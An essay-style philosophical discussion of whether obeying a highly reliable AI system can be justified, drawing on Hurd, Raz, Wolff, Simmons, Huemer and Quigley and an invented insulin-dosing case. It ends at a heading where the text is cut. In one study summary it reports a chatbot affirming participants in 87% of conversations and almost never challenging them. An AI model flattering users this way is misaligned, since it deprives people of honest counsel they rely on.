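# The paradox of authority and obedience to a reliable AI

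## Commands, advice and what it would mean to obey an AI

The paradox of authority is a problem in moral, political and legal philosophy. It seems that someone with authority over others can give them a duty to do something just by telling them to do it. Yet a sensible adult does what she has most reason to do, and it is hard to see how another person's say-so could change what that is. Philosophers have mostly discussed the paradox in connection with states and their laws, but it arises for any source of directives (utterances that tell someone what to do, whether as orders or advice), including an AI system that answers the question "what should I do?".

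The AI case is simpler than the political one in one respect. A government that wants obedience can appeal to elections or to the order it keeps, while an AI system has at most a record of being right. The AI case is therefore useful for examining how far reliability alone can justify obedience.

Many people now ask AI systems for advice. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health-related reason, 22% to find out about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). Anthropic's *How people ask Claude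 for personal guidance* (2026) found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in only about 6% of sampled conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Health was the largest topic among these, at 27%, and some of the questions were about medication doses.

### Advice, requests and commands

Much of the vocabulary comes from legal philosophy. In *Challenging Authority* (1991), a law-review article on whether laws can bind anyone, Heidi Hurd sorts directives by how they affect, or claim to affect, the hearer's reasons. A reason here is a consideration for or against doing something.

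Suppose a friend who knows the weather advises a man to take his umbrella. If she is reliable, he now has good grounds to think that it is going to rain and that he will get wet without it. Those are his reasons for taking the umbrella, and they existed before she spoke. Her advice is evidence for them, but the fact that she gave it is not a further reason to take the umbrella. Hurd calls a person whose word works in this way a theoretical authority. By her definition, X is a theoretical authority for Y if and only if X's telling Y that she ought to do something gives Y a reason to believe that there are reasons for her to do it.

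A theoretical authority may know better than a person even about that person's own mind. One of Hurd's examples is a psychotherapist who tells a patient that her behaviour towards her parents comes from latent anger. Hurd grants that it can be irrational to ignore good advice, but on her account the advice itself obligates nobody. If the man in the weather example must take the umbrella, it is because of the rain and whatever depends on his staying dry.

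A request works differently, by adding a reason to act. When a woman asks a friend for help, the friend may already see that she needs it, and may already have reasons of fairness or friendship to give it. Her asking gives the friend one more. Hurd, following the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz, calls this kind of reason content-independent, because it comes from the fact that somebody said something and not from the merits of what they said. Raz identifies such reasons by the fact that the same person's say-so could, within limits, have been a reason for quite different acts, even contradictory ones. If the woman had asked her friend to stay away, that would have been a reason to stay away. Hurd calls the power to give people such reasons influential authority. This authority is limited, because the friend weighs the request against other considerations and may properly find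 that they outweigh it.

Now suppose a mother orders her son to take his umbrella. He asks why, and she replies, "Because I told you to." She means her words to settle the matter, not to be weighed against how much he hates carrying it. Someone who gives a command claims to give the hearer a new, content-independent reason to do as the speaker directs, and also a reason not to act on the reasons against doing it. Raz calls the second an exclusionary reason, and the two together a protected reason. Hurd's definition is that X has practical authority over Y if and only if X's stating "Let Y do this" gives Y a new and sufficient reason to do it.

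Hurd's other example is a driver at a red light at two in the morning, on an empty boulevard with perfect visibility. If the light were only advice about when to cross, it would be bad advice, and the driver could ignore it without guilt. Most drivers wait anyway. They treat the light both as a reason to wait and as a reason not to act on the obvious fact that crossing would be safe.

Of these ideas the exclusionary reason is the least familiar and the most disputed. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, quotes Raz's own description of it as the "central new idea concerning practical reason" in one of his early books. Raz's standard illustration is a person who comes to the end of an exhausting day with a business offer to accept or reject before the evening is out. The offer looks good to her. She turns it down anyway, because she doesn't trust herself to judge such things when she is this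 tired. On Raz's view her tiredness isn't a fault in the offer, to go on the scales beside the risk and the likely profit. It is a reason not to act on her reading of the scales at all. (Hurd denies that the example shows any such thing.)

An exclusionary reason, which is easily mistaken for a very heavy one, rules out acting on the opposing reasons, however heavy they are, instead of outweighing them. It need not stop anyone from thinking about them, so it is narrower than what Hart described, a commander who intends to cut off the hearer's own deliberation. The boy can go on believing that umbrellas are ridiculous, provided he carries his to school.

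### Authority, power and obedience

Hurd defines authority by its effect on reasons, while an older definition is based on rights. In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, an extract from his book *In Defense of Anarchism*, Robert Paul Wolff (1970) defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, and distinguishes it from power, the ability to compel. Wolff hands his wallet to a thief with a gun because losing the money is better than what the thief threatens, but nobody would conclude that the thief had a right to it. He normally pays his taxes even when he thinks he could get away with not paying, because he believes the government has a right to tax him. Even a tax dodger acknowledges this right, since we say that he cheats the government, and nobody talks of cheating a thief.

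Software can have power in Wolff's sense. If an insulin pump's controller blocks every dose but one, the wearer gets that dose, but this doesn't settle whether she had a duty to accept it.

The word "authority" also has two senses. Saying that someone has authority can mean that people accept their claim to it, or that the claim is legitimate, so people ought to obey. Wolff lists long tradition, a forceful personality and the mere sight of a uniform among the things that produce acceptance. Historians and pollsters can observe this acceptance, but it doesn't show that anyone has a right to rule, so legitimacy has to be argued for separately.

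Evidence that people trust AI systems is therefore evidence about acceptance, and even then it needs careful reading. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. This may be partly because the chatbot affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations and almost never challenged anyone outright, which gave participants little occasion to obey it.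 When the researchers gave the donation decision to the model directly, it donated the whole £97 in all 20 runs. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, close to what the human advisers proposed.

Wolff defines obedience as doing what someone tells you to do "because he tells you to do it". Doing the same thing for any other reason is mere compliance. In his example, the captain of a sinking ship is giving orders about the lifeboats. A passenger does as the captain says because everyone else is doing so and a dissenter would only add to the confusion. He would do the same if another passenger had started shouting orders and the crowd had followed, so he is complying with the captain, not obeying him. Someone who hears an order, thinks it over and comes to see that it is right isn't obeying either, because the order only prompted her to notice what she ought to do anyway.

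Studies of whether people follow AI advice nearly always measure compliance. In a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, 75% of participants who had discussed a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes reported following its advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). But this figure doesn't distinguish between participants who found the arguments good, those who trusted the source and any who followed the advice simply because the chatbot told them to. The philosophical arguments are about the last group.

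### Two challenges and one thesis

Wolff challenges authority on moral grounds. He argues that anyone who can choose and reason has a duty to decide for herself what she ought to do, and that she neglects this duty if she obeys a command just because it is a command.

Hurd argues that the idea of practical authority is incoherent. In her view, reason requires people to act on the balance of reasons as they see it, so acting against that balance solely because someone commands it seems irrational by definition.

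Hurd thinks her version goes deeper, since Wolff's notion of autonomous judgment already relies on standards of rational choice. Neither argument mentions machines, and neither depends on the commander being ignorant or wicked. If one of them succeeds, it should hold against a very well-informed commander too, and that suggests a thesis about AI: even a highly reliable AI can only advise. (Hurd's middle category, the request, matters less here. It would be odd to take the smaller dose of a drug as a favour to one's software.)

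An invented case makes the thesis easier to test. A woman with diabetes must choose between a smaller and a larger dose of insulin, only one of which is right. Her AI assistant picks the right dose 95 times in 100, and she picks it 70 times in 100 on the same questions when she decides alone. She knows both figures. The capability gap, the difference between how often the AI is right and how often the person is, is 25 percentage points. Tonight the assistant says "take the smaller dose", but she thinks the larger is right.

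She might inject the smaller dose for several reasons. She might recheck her calculation and find a mistake. She might find no mistake, but reason that a source with that record is more likely to be right than she is. Or she might inject it because the assistant told her to, and treat her own calculation as something she is no longer free to act on. She obeys only in the last case, although the dose is the same in all three.

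### What "can only advise" might mean

The thesis contains at least three claims, and an argument that establishes one of them may not establish the others.

It might mean that the AI cannot create duties. On this reading, when "take the smaller dose" appears on the screen, the woman comes under no new obligation. Obligations differ from weighty reasons, as two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* show. High courts have important reasons not to reverse themselves too often, but no legal obligation not to. People do have an obligation to keep off a stranger's lawn, though the reason for keeping off may be trivial. So the assistant's record could give the woman an excellent reason to take the smaller dose without giving her a duty to take it.

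If the assistant does lack this power, the reason is probably its relationship to the user rather than any inability to give orders. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and lawmaking, sets out what Raz called the material conditions for claiming authority. A would-be authority must be able to communicate its directives, and the people who receive them must be able to identify them without first weighing the reasons for and against. "Take the smaller dose" easily meets both conditions. But a boss may properly give orders to an employee and not the reverse, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) observe in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*. This holds even when the employee knows the job better.

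Alternatively, the thesis might be a rule that the user ought never to do something just because the AI said so. This goes further than denying that the AI can create duties. Someone who is certain that she owes her assistant nothing might still decide, after some months, to inject whatever dose it names without questioning it. On a given evening, she may well then be acting just because it said so. The question for this version of the thesis is whether she would be doing anything wrong or foolish. The phrase "just because" also matters, since if she takes the smaller dose because the assistant's record makes that dose probably right, she is using its output as evidence and, in Hurd's terms, has taken advice.

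The thesis might instead concern how she makes up her mind, and require her always to weigh the AI's output against her own view. Calling the AI an adviser doesn't establish this, because there is more than one way to take advice. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes two views of what to believe when a reliable AI system gives a verdict. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, the verdict replaces the user's own reasons for or against the belief. On the total evidence view, which Lange defends, the verdict is added to those reasons, usually with a lot of weight. But on both views, the AI is purely a guide to what is true, so someone could accept that it never commands anyone and still hold that the woman should set her own guess aside.

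People often weigh an AI's advice against their own judgment. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions chose a portfolio, received an AI-generated recommendation and could then revise their choice. The typical reviser made about half of the recommended adjustment, along with other changes unrelated to the advice. A portfolio allows this compromise, which is natural for someone who half trusts a source. The woman with the insulin can be half persuaded too, but she has only two doses to choose from and will have to inject one of them.

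## Wolff's argument that autonomy forbids obedience

Wolff began by looking for a justification of authority. In the preface to *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), he recalls telling a class at Columbia University that he would state the fundamental problem of political philosophy and then solve it. The problem was how people can decide for themselves what is right and still live under a state with a right to command them. Halfway through the semester he had to admit that he had no solution, and he later concluded that there was no justification to find. Shapiro (2013), in *Autoridad*, traces the problem to the earlier anarchist William Godwin and credits Wolff with making it popular.

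### The premises

Wolff doesn't number his premises, but they come to this:

1. To have authority over someone is to have a right to command her and a right to her obedience.
2. To obey is to do what someone says because he says it.
3. Anyone who can choose and reason has a continuing duty to take responsibility for what she does.
4. Taking responsibility means making the final decision about what one should do.
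5. Someone who obeys leaves the final decision to the person who gives the orders.
6. So no one can have a duty to obey, and no one has authority over anyone else.

The last step assumes that a person cannot have a duty to do what she has a duty not to do. That assumption is safe if the duty to decide for oneself has no exceptions, but if other duties can outweigh it, the conclusion doesn't follow.

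Wolff takes his premises about responsibility from Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. He assumes that people are responsible for their actions, and agrees with Kant that they must therefore be free to choose them. A duty to take responsibility requires both this freedom and the ability to reason about one's choices. Wolff excuses children in part, because their reason is still developing, and the insane entirely, because he takes them to lack free will. Someone with both abilities has to try to work out what she ought to do, which involves gathering knowledge, examining her motives, predicting outcomes and criticising her principles. Her conclusions are imperatives that she addresses to herself, so in Kant's terms she gives herself laws, and this is moral autonomy. An autonomous person may do what somebody else tells her to do, but never because he told her. If she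 lets another person settle the principles she acts on, she commits what Wolff thinks Kant might have called "the sin of willful heteronomy", heteronomy being rule by something other than one's own reason.

It is unclear how much of Kant's ethics this commits him to. Wolff admits in the preface that he has "simply taken for granted an entire ethical theory". According to Ward's *Never Trust a Wolff?*, a later book by Wolff keeps Kant's test for ruling actions out but denies that it can generate positive duties. In that book, people have moral obligations to one another only through actual or implied agreements. The duty of autonomy binds people without their agreement, so presumably each person owes it to herself. The only support for this duty in *In Defense of Anarchism* is its supposed connection with responsibility.

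### Why a better ruler would not help

Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, classifies Wolff's argument as mainly a priori, meaning that it rests on the idea of justified authority and not on evidence about how states behave. None of its premises is about bad government. Wolff puts the just state in the same category as the round square. He holds that all authority is equally illegitimate, though some authorities are more worthy of support than others.

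Wolff also denies that the conflict between authority and autonomy comes from human ignorance or selfishness, since he finds it even in an imagined society of rational people of good will. This makes his argument easier to apply to AI than most criticisms of government, which depend on rulers being corrupt or ill informed. The case for obeying a very reliable assistant resembles Plato's case for philosopher-kings, that people should submit to those with superior knowledge. Wolff mentions this as one of the oldest arguments for authority but doesn't rebut it separately. His premises make that unnecessary, because a person who obeys a wise commander has still left the final decision to somebody else.

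Wolff allows one exception, a unanimous direct democracy, in which every citizen votes on every law and a single vote against a law defeats it. He thinks such a community could have authority over its members while leaving them autonomous, though only in rather bizarre circumstances. The laws bind each citizen because she willed them, whether or not they are good. The exception does not extend to a reliable AI, since the woman with diabetes did not help to write the directive on her screen.

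Even so, one of Wolff's arguments seems to make reliability matter. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that a citizen who loses a vote remains free, because he wanted whatever law served the general good and the result shows that he was wrong about which law that was. Wolff explains the reasoning with a hospital case. An intern mistakes appendicitis for poisoning and orders a stomach pump, which would kill the patient. By canceling the order, the resident in charge helps the intern achieve what he wanted, which was to cure the patient. Wolff objects to Rousseau that majorities are not always right, so losing a vote doesn't show that a citizen was mistaken. This objection leaves open what Wolff would say about a source that was always right.

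The insulin case has the features that make the hospital case persuasive. The woman wants the correct dose, there is a fact about which dose that is, and she has no attachment to the larger one for its own sake. But Wolff's definition of autonomy concerns who makes the decision, and in the hospital the resident makes it. By that definition an infallible commander would give people what they want and still cost them their autonomy. (The assistant, at 95 in 100, is not infallible anyway.)

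### The mathematician, the explorer, the captain and the doctor

Wolff allows that a responsible person may learn about his moral obligations from others, but only the way a mathematician learns from a colleague's proof, which he can see is valid although he would never have thought of it himself. Wolff rules out learning about morality the way an audience learns from an explorer, by accepting his account of places they cannot see. A responsible person may listen to advice, but he makes it his own "by determining for himself whether it is good ...".

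This description of mathematicians is idealised, since they routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never read. The contrast is really between accepting a claim because one has checked it and accepting it on trust, and mathematicians do both. If a claim's author turned out to be a fraud, a mathematician could still defend the claim only if he had checked it.

On a sinking ship, a passenger who does what the captain orders to avoid adding to the confusion is complying without obeying. Wolff concludes that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as a command for an autonomous person. Such a person considers the fact that somebody is issuing orders and that others expect people to follow them, along with everything else, and this fact may even be what makes the action worth doing.

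Wolff's example of the captain is less useful for AI advice than it first appears. In the example, people have reason to obey the captain because disobedience could panic the crowd, and his knowledge of ships plays no part. The woman choosing a dose has no crowd around her that might panic if she ignores the assistant. If she has a reason to follow its advice, it is that the advice is probably right.

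The doctor is a much closer comparison. When Wolff places himself in his doctor's hands, he commits himself to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes. He counts this as giving up autonomy, though only about his health. On his account, people can give up autonomy in many degrees. Someone may give up her own judgment on a single question or for a fixed period, or accept every command except an order to kill.

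Wolff then concedes that the case of the doctor shows it is at least sometimes reasonable to give up one's autonomy. He even wonders whether, now that so much depends on experts, "it is ever reasonable not to do so!"

Wolff never really answers his own question. Soon afterwards he insists that people must achieve autonomy "wherever and whenever possible", and that this can mean acquiring technical knowledge. He says American citizens have an obligation to learn enough science to follow debates about nuclear policy and reach their own conclusions. In a footnote, he explains that a citizen who doesn't understand atomic radiation can't have an opinion on whether bomb shelters would work. The choice between a first-strike and a second-strike strategy depends on whether they would, so she is at the mercy of her representatives on that choice. He thinks the obligation is lighter than it sounds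 because policy very rarely depends on technical details, but insulin doses depend almost entirely on them.

### How strong is the duty?

Readers disagree about how strict Wolff means the duty of autonomy to be. Baugh's thesis on Wolff's anarchism, *Strange anarchy*, takes it to be an "overriding obligation". *A Critique of Pure Anarchism* (2020) attributes to him the milder view that people are "normally obliged" to remain autonomous. Wolff's book supports both readings. He calls autonomy the primary obligation of man and says that giving up the commitment to it is out of the question, but he also thinks it reasonable to put oneself in a doctor's hands.

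If the duty of autonomy is absolute, the doctor's patient does wrong, however sensibly he behaves, and so would the woman with diabetes if she let the assistant's record override her own calculation. Over 100 evenings like this one, she would inject the wrong dose 30 times if she relied on her own judgment and 5 times if she followed the assistant. Wolff needs a stronger defence of a duty that would require her to make 25 more medical errors, with no exception for the danger.

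Now suppose that other considerations can outweigh the duty of autonomy. This is more plausible and fits Wolff's remarks about the doctor. *Authority Plurality and Anarchist Scepticism*, for instance, treats respect for autonomy as one of several moral demands that can conflict. Ward lists several critics who accused Wolff of valuing autonomy at the expense of other virtues. If the woman is alone tonight with a small child, her duty to stay well enough to look after him may matter more than her duty to think for herself. But if such cases are possible, the argument no longer rules out a duty to obey. It shows at most that obedience involves a moral loss, which anyone who claims authority would have to justify.

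Wolff's treatment of promises weakens the conclusion further. He accepts that people who promise to obey a government are obligated to obey it, though they give up their autonomy by doing so. So people can have a duty to obey, and his objection must be that they ought not to take one on. Critics reply that he would then have to forbid ordinary promises as well.

If we read Wolff's duty of autonomy as weighty but not absolute, we can keep most of what he says about politics. Such a duty might forbid submission to a state, which claims obedience on nearly everything, for life, and still permit trust in a doctor, who is in charge of one kind of question for as long as the patient chooses. Wolff is harshest about people who willingly accept the rule of others and give up their duty "unceasingly to weigh the merits" of what they do. But an assistant that advises only on insulin is much more like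 the doctor than the state, so on this reading his argument would not rule out obeying it.

### From being responsible to deciding everything oneself

Wolff derives the duty to be autonomous from responsibility. When he sums up the case against the state, he supposes that everyone has a continuing obligation to achieve "the highest degree of autonomy possible". It is doubtful that being responsible commits anyone to this.

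Wolff explains taking responsibility in two ways. He first says it involves trying to find out what one ought to do, and that a responsible person doesn't neglect that task. Later he says it means making the final decisions about what one should do. These often amount to the same thing, but they differ when somebody else is in a better position to know. A father who finds a strange rash on his baby and calls a doctor is trying to find out what he ought to do. If he refused to call because he wanted to reach his own conclusion, he would keep the final decision, but refusing would make him look less responsible.

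Even if responsible people must make their own final decisions, that doesn't mean they must be as autonomous as possible. A duty to look after one's health is not a duty to be as healthy as possible, which would leave time for nothing else. Autonomy also takes time and attention, and a person who checks every technical claim she relies on will have less of both for decisions that matter more to her, including moral ones. As Wolff himself says, obeying doesn't make her any less responsible for what she does, so her responsibility can't determine how much she ought to deliberate.

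Wolff could answer by appealing to dignity. He writes that a person who lets someone else determine his principles repudiates the freedom and reason that give him dignity. This is partly right. An adult who could think about how she lives but never does is failing at something, even if the instructions she follows are excellent. But deciding whom to trust, on which questions and how far, also takes freedom and reason. The appeal to dignity is much stronger against a person who hands over all her decisions than against one who asks for help with a dose of medicine.

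### Moral questions and technical ones

The argument can be limited to moral questions. The contrast between the mathematician and the explorer is about how a person learns her moral obligations, and believing an explorer about the course of a river doesn't seem to compromise anyone's moral autonomy. Coyne (2021), in *Liberal Theories of Political Authority*, describes the conflict in a way that fits this reading. Legitimate authority gives the state a right that citizens not act on some considerations they find morally important, but respect for autonomy requires citizens to follow their own understanding of what morality gives them reason to do.

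On this narrower view, the woman can trust her assistant about how each dose will affect her blood sugar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates theoretical authority with a doctor's diagnosis, and the assistant's prediction would be like that diagnosis. The woman would still decide what the insulin should achieve, including how much risk of dangerously low blood sugar overnight she would accept to bring down a high reading.

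But Wolff's examples also include medical treatment and bomb shelters, which are largely technical questions. He explains in his footnote on radiation why he thinks they matter. A person who depends on others for the relevant facts may be unable to judge a decision that rests on them, even if it is formally hers. He could still allow a patient to accept a diagnosis on trust, because the patient in his example forfeits autonomy by committing to follow whatever treatment the doctor prescribes.

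"Take the smaller dose" blurs that distinction. If the software's designers assumed that users would rather have high blood sugar for a few hours than risk a dangerous low, the recommendation already contains a value judgment. The user might agree with it, but she can't tell from the recommendation alone that anyone has made it. An assistant that predicted her blood sugar under each dose would leave more of the choice to her, though she would still be taking the predictions on trust.

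### The result for the insulin dose

Wolff has no objection if the woman rechecks her figures and finds a mistake, because she can then see for herself that the smaller dose is right. But on his view, she forfeits her autonomy on this question if she injects that dose simply because the assistant told her to.

The difficult case is when she rechecks everything, still thinks the larger dose is right, but takes the smaller one because of the assistant's record. This seems much like believing the explorer, though most people would call it taking advice. She can't see for herself that the smaller dose is right, and when she checked the advice, she concluded that it was bad. If autonomy means accepting only what one can verify, then Wolff's premises count against deferring to an AI adviser as well as obeying an AI commander. Whether the assistant phrased the directive as a suggestion or an order,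 she would be acting against her own calculation because of the directive's source.

*Theoretical Anarchism*, a paper comparing authority over belief with authority over action, similarly concludes that we should accept anarchism about both or neither, unless someone can point to a relevant difference between them.

Wolff offers a possible way out in a passage on making decisions by lot. A man lost in a forest, with no idea which path is best, may spin round with his eyes closed and walk whichever way he ends up facing. Wolff says this doesn't compromise the man's autonomy, because the duty of autonomy "dictates only that I use all available information". The assistant's record is available information, and very good information. The assistant gets 5 out of 100 questions wrong, so the woman can be right against it on at most 5. If she is right against it on all 5, it is right against her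 on 30, because it gets 25 more questions right than she does. If she is right against it on fewer than 5, the assistant is even more likely to be right when they disagree. The assistant is therefore right in at least six out of seven disagreements, and she would fail in her duty to use all available information if she ignored this.

*In Defense of Anarchism* doesn't choose between the two standards, which give opposite answers tonight. She may not defer if she must see the reasons for herself, but she probably should if she must use all the information she has. Even the more lenient standard doesn't favor advice over commands, because an assistant with the same record that issued orders would give her the same evidence. She could follow its orders because they were probably right, and Wolff wouldn't count that as obedience.

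The stricter standard also has an odd consequence. Since the duty applies only where autonomy is possible, it would weigh least on people with little knowledge. A patient who doesn't know how to calculate a dose has no judgment of her own to set aside tonight, so she might follow the assistant without neglecting the duty, though Wolff would presumably tell her to learn eventually. The woman in the example can do the calculation and usually gets it right, so the duty applies to her, even though she would be safer if she were free to follow the assistant.

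So restricting an AI to advice protects autonomy, in Wolff's stricter sense, only if the user can check the advice. Suppose the assistant shows its working and the woman sees that she counted 60 grams of carbohydrate in a meal that contained 40. She can then take the smaller dose for a reason she understands, much as a mathematician accepts a colleague's correction. If the assistant shows no working, or working she can't follow, she has to take its word as she would an explorer's, even if it phrases every message as a suggestion.

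## Complying without a duty to obey

The later philosophical anarchists A. John Simmons and Michael Huemer agree with Wolff that existing governments have no right to obedience, but neither relies on a duty of autonomy. Both think people should still do much of what the law requires. Their position closely resembles that of someone who follows an AI nearly all the time without believing that she has to.

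### Impossible authority and missing authority

Simmons's *Philosophical Anarchism* (2012) distinguishes a priori from a posteriori anarchism. A priori anarchists, such as Wolff, hold that no possible state could be legitimate, because something essential to states, such as coercion or hierarchy, makes them illegitimate. A posteriori anarchists think that a legitimate state could exist but that none does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017) includes Noam Chomsky among the a posteriori anarchists. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims authority, and thinks a grandfather can meet it when he stops a child from running into the street, but that states rarely can.

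Simmons recommends the a posteriori version. He shares the worry that Wolff's view would rule out ordinary promises, and sees no other way for an anarchist who values free choice to object to a state that every member freely joined. It is much easier to argue that no actual state comes close to that ideal.

If authority is impossible, no AI can have it. But if it is possible and depends on something that states lack, we have to ask whether an AI has that thing or could acquire it.

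### Being good and having a right to rule

Simmons (1999) argues in *Justification and Legitimacy* that philosophers often confuse a state's justification with its legitimacy. Justifying a state means showing that it is morally acceptable and better than any feasible arrangement without a state. A state's legitimacy is its exclusive right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply and to use force if they don't. Like John Locke, Simmons thinks this right has to come from dealings between the state and each individual, normally from that person's free consent. A state can therefore have authority over one person but not over her neighbour. Since few people have consented, he concludes that no existing state is legitimate for even a majority of its subjects, though some are decent and deserve support.

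Simmons compares a state to a company. A company may be efficient and generous, but this doesn't entitle it to bill people who never bought anything from it. The comparison suits an AI assistant well. The assistant's record is a virtue, like a company's efficiency. If the woman with diabetes has a subscription, she owes the provider its fee, but neither the subscription nor the record entitles anyone to have her inject the dose on her screen.

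Philosophers influenced by Kant object that a just state doesn't need anyone's consent, because people have duties to one another that they can fulfil only as members of a state. Simmons replies that a state can provide security and justice without every resident taking part. People can also promote justice without being subject to the government they help, as American pilots did when they went to England and China to resist invasion.

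In an essay for Cato Unbound (2013), Huemer argues from everyday morality. He imagines a man named Sam who demands money from his neighbours for a charity that helps his poor nieces and nephews, and locks up anyone who refuses. Almost everyone would condemn Sam, but many people accept similar conduct from a government. Huemer considers whether the social contract, democracy or the benefits of order could justify treating the two cases differently, and concludes that none of them does.

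The benefits of order are the most relevant here because the case for obeying an AI also rests on benefits. In *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority*, Huemer (2025) imagines a passenger on a leaking lifeboat who draws a gun and orders the others to bail. She is justified if the boat would otherwise sink, but this doesn't make her the boat's ruler. Huemer's 2013 book, as quoted in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, calls such an entitlement "highly specific and content-dependent". She may not force the others to pray to Poseidon or to give $50 to her friend. The passengers ought to bail because the boat is sinking, and they would have no such reason to obey if she told them to scoop water in.

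Econlib (2013) presents an argument for a duty to obey based on cases like this. The argument is that if somebody may rightfully force you to do something, you should do it voluntarily, and since governments may force people to do things that have very good consequences, people are morally obliged to obey laws that have such consequences. But even if this argument works, it establishes only a duty to obey good laws, not a duty to obey the government whether or not its laws are good.

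Much of Huemer's case is about the right to coerce, which has no bearing on an assistant that only displays messages, but his point about obligation still applies. If saving everyone on the boat doesn't give the passenger a general claim to obedience, it is hard to see why a long run of correct doses would give the assistant one.

Raz and Leslie Green, legal philosophers who are not anarchists, also deny that citizens have a general duty to obey the law. Raz thinks authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject. In his example, described in Quigley's *Against Deference to Authority* (2023), a pharmacologist knows so much about drugs that drug regulations have no authority over her, though other laws may. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, notes that recent discussions have been quite sceptical of a duty to obey every law because it is law.

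### What people should do instead

For Simmons, the absence of a duty to obey is only one consideration among many. Murder and assault would be wrong even if no law prohibited them, and breaking other laws can cause suffering or upset plans people have reasonably made. He therefore tells people to weigh the reasons in each case, which in a decent state will often favour complying with the law. He thinks people may disobey many paternalistic laws and laws against victimless conduct, and sometimes refuse military service or certain taxes. Huemer (2013), in *The Problem of Political Authority*, adds that officials should refuse to carry out unjust laws and juries should refuse to convict people under them.

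The legal philosopher Chaim Gans objects that anarchists such as Simmons make a radical claim but draw tame conclusions from it, and that they get their intuitive support from trivial cases such as crossing an empty street at three in the morning. He would presumably say the same of Hurd's driver at the red light. Simmons replies that anarchists and loyal subjects still disagree about why people should comply and to whom they owe compliance. The loyal subject thinks she owes it to the government, or to her fellow citizens as citizens, while the anarchist thinks she owes it to the people she would otherwise harm. In practice, the two differ mainly over laws that a person can break without harming anyone.

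### Coordination and disagreement

Rules that merely coordinate people lose little force without a duty to obey them. Once most drivers keep to the left, each driver has an excellent reason to do the same, even if a criminal gang started the practice. Quigley argues that we can usually explain such reasons by what people expect others to do, without supposing that anyone has authority.

A duty to obey is harder to do without when people disagree about what the rule should be. Suppose a town in a drought lets residents water their gardens on two evenings a week. One resident has studied the reservoir figures and believes three would be safe. A single garden makes no noticeable difference to the reservoir, so if she weighs only the effects of her own watering, she has almost no reason to stop at two. A duty to obey would give her a reason that doesn't depend on her effect on the reservoir or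 on whether she is right about the figures.

Simmons can say that she owes her neighbours a fair share of the effort, but the residents disagree about what a fair share is, and the rule was meant to settle that. Huemer holds that people who disagree with a policy do not act unfairly by refusing to cooperate with it. If half the town reasons this way, the reservoir may run low even though everyone has thought carefully.

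Huemer expects widespread scepticism about authority to produce a freer and more just society, not disorder. He also points to the danger of obedience, citing Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which two-thirds of participants followed orders to the end and gave another person what seemed to be lethal electric shocks. These experiments are good evidence that people obey when they shouldn't, but much weaker evidence about whether a town could ration its water if its residents didn't believe they had a duty to obey.

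### Quigley's habit of obeying

Weighing every law on its merits would also take far too much time. Travis Quigley proposes something between constant deliberation and obedience. He accepts Raz's test for authority, which is whether a person would act better by following the directives than by relying on her own judgment. If she would, Raz thinks she should treat the directives as excluding some of her own reasons, but Quigley argues that she would do better with a habit of following them.

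In one of Quigley's cases, a government sensibly bans travel between districts during a pandemic. A man's loved one is suffering a few streets away, across a district boundary, and cannot get proper care there. The man is no expert on epidemics, but he knows something important about his own situation that the officials don't. Quigley calls this accidental expertise. Raz can make an exception for the pharmacologist because her expertise covers a definite field. Accidental expertise can turn up anywhere, so people cannot tell in advance where the law's authority over them stops. The man could find out whether the ban binds him only by weighing the reasons it is meant to exclude.

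A habit, in Quigley's sense, is a trained, automatic tendency to do the usual thing, which gives way to deliberation when something unusual happens. Most commuters don't think about their route until they hear of roadworks on it, and then they can consider anything they like. Breaking a good habit weakens it, so a person also has some reason to comply with a poor rule now and then.

Quigley makes a good case that excluding one's own reasons can have perverse results. He is less convincing on whether people with the kind of habit he describes would do better overall, because he relies on examples where stopping to think is clearly a good idea. People are quick to see their own circumstances as special when that suits them. Quigley suggests that they might disobey only when they are, say, more than 75% confident that the law is wrong, but this helps only if their confidence is a good guide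 to their accuracy. Such a habit also doesn't protect against mistaken instructions that look ordinary.

The insulin case suggests which surprising answers should interrupt the woman's habit of complying. If she ate a dessert and forgot to enter it, the assistant has calculated a dose for a smaller meal than the one she had. Its past accuracy is then a poor guide to tonight's answer, and she should correct the entry or work out the dose again. Disagreement alone isn't enough to interrupt the habit, since the assistant is usually right when they disagree.

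With a habit like this, a user could almost always follow an AI's directives without owing it anything. If she stopped using it tomorrow, she would normally wrong no one. If she stopped carelessly and made herself ill, she might wrong her child, but the duty she breached would be to the child.

Simmons's argument leaves open the possibility that people could give an AI authority by consenting to it. But installing an app is not a promise to obey it, and it is unclear whether software could receive such a promise. A delivery driver whose contract requires her to follow an app's route has a duty to do so, but she owes that duty to her employer. A posteriori anarchism therefore supports the claim that AI systems cannot now create duties just by issuing directives, but it does not show that none ever could. It also gives users no general reason to stop following those directives.

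### A navigation system that prevents a jam

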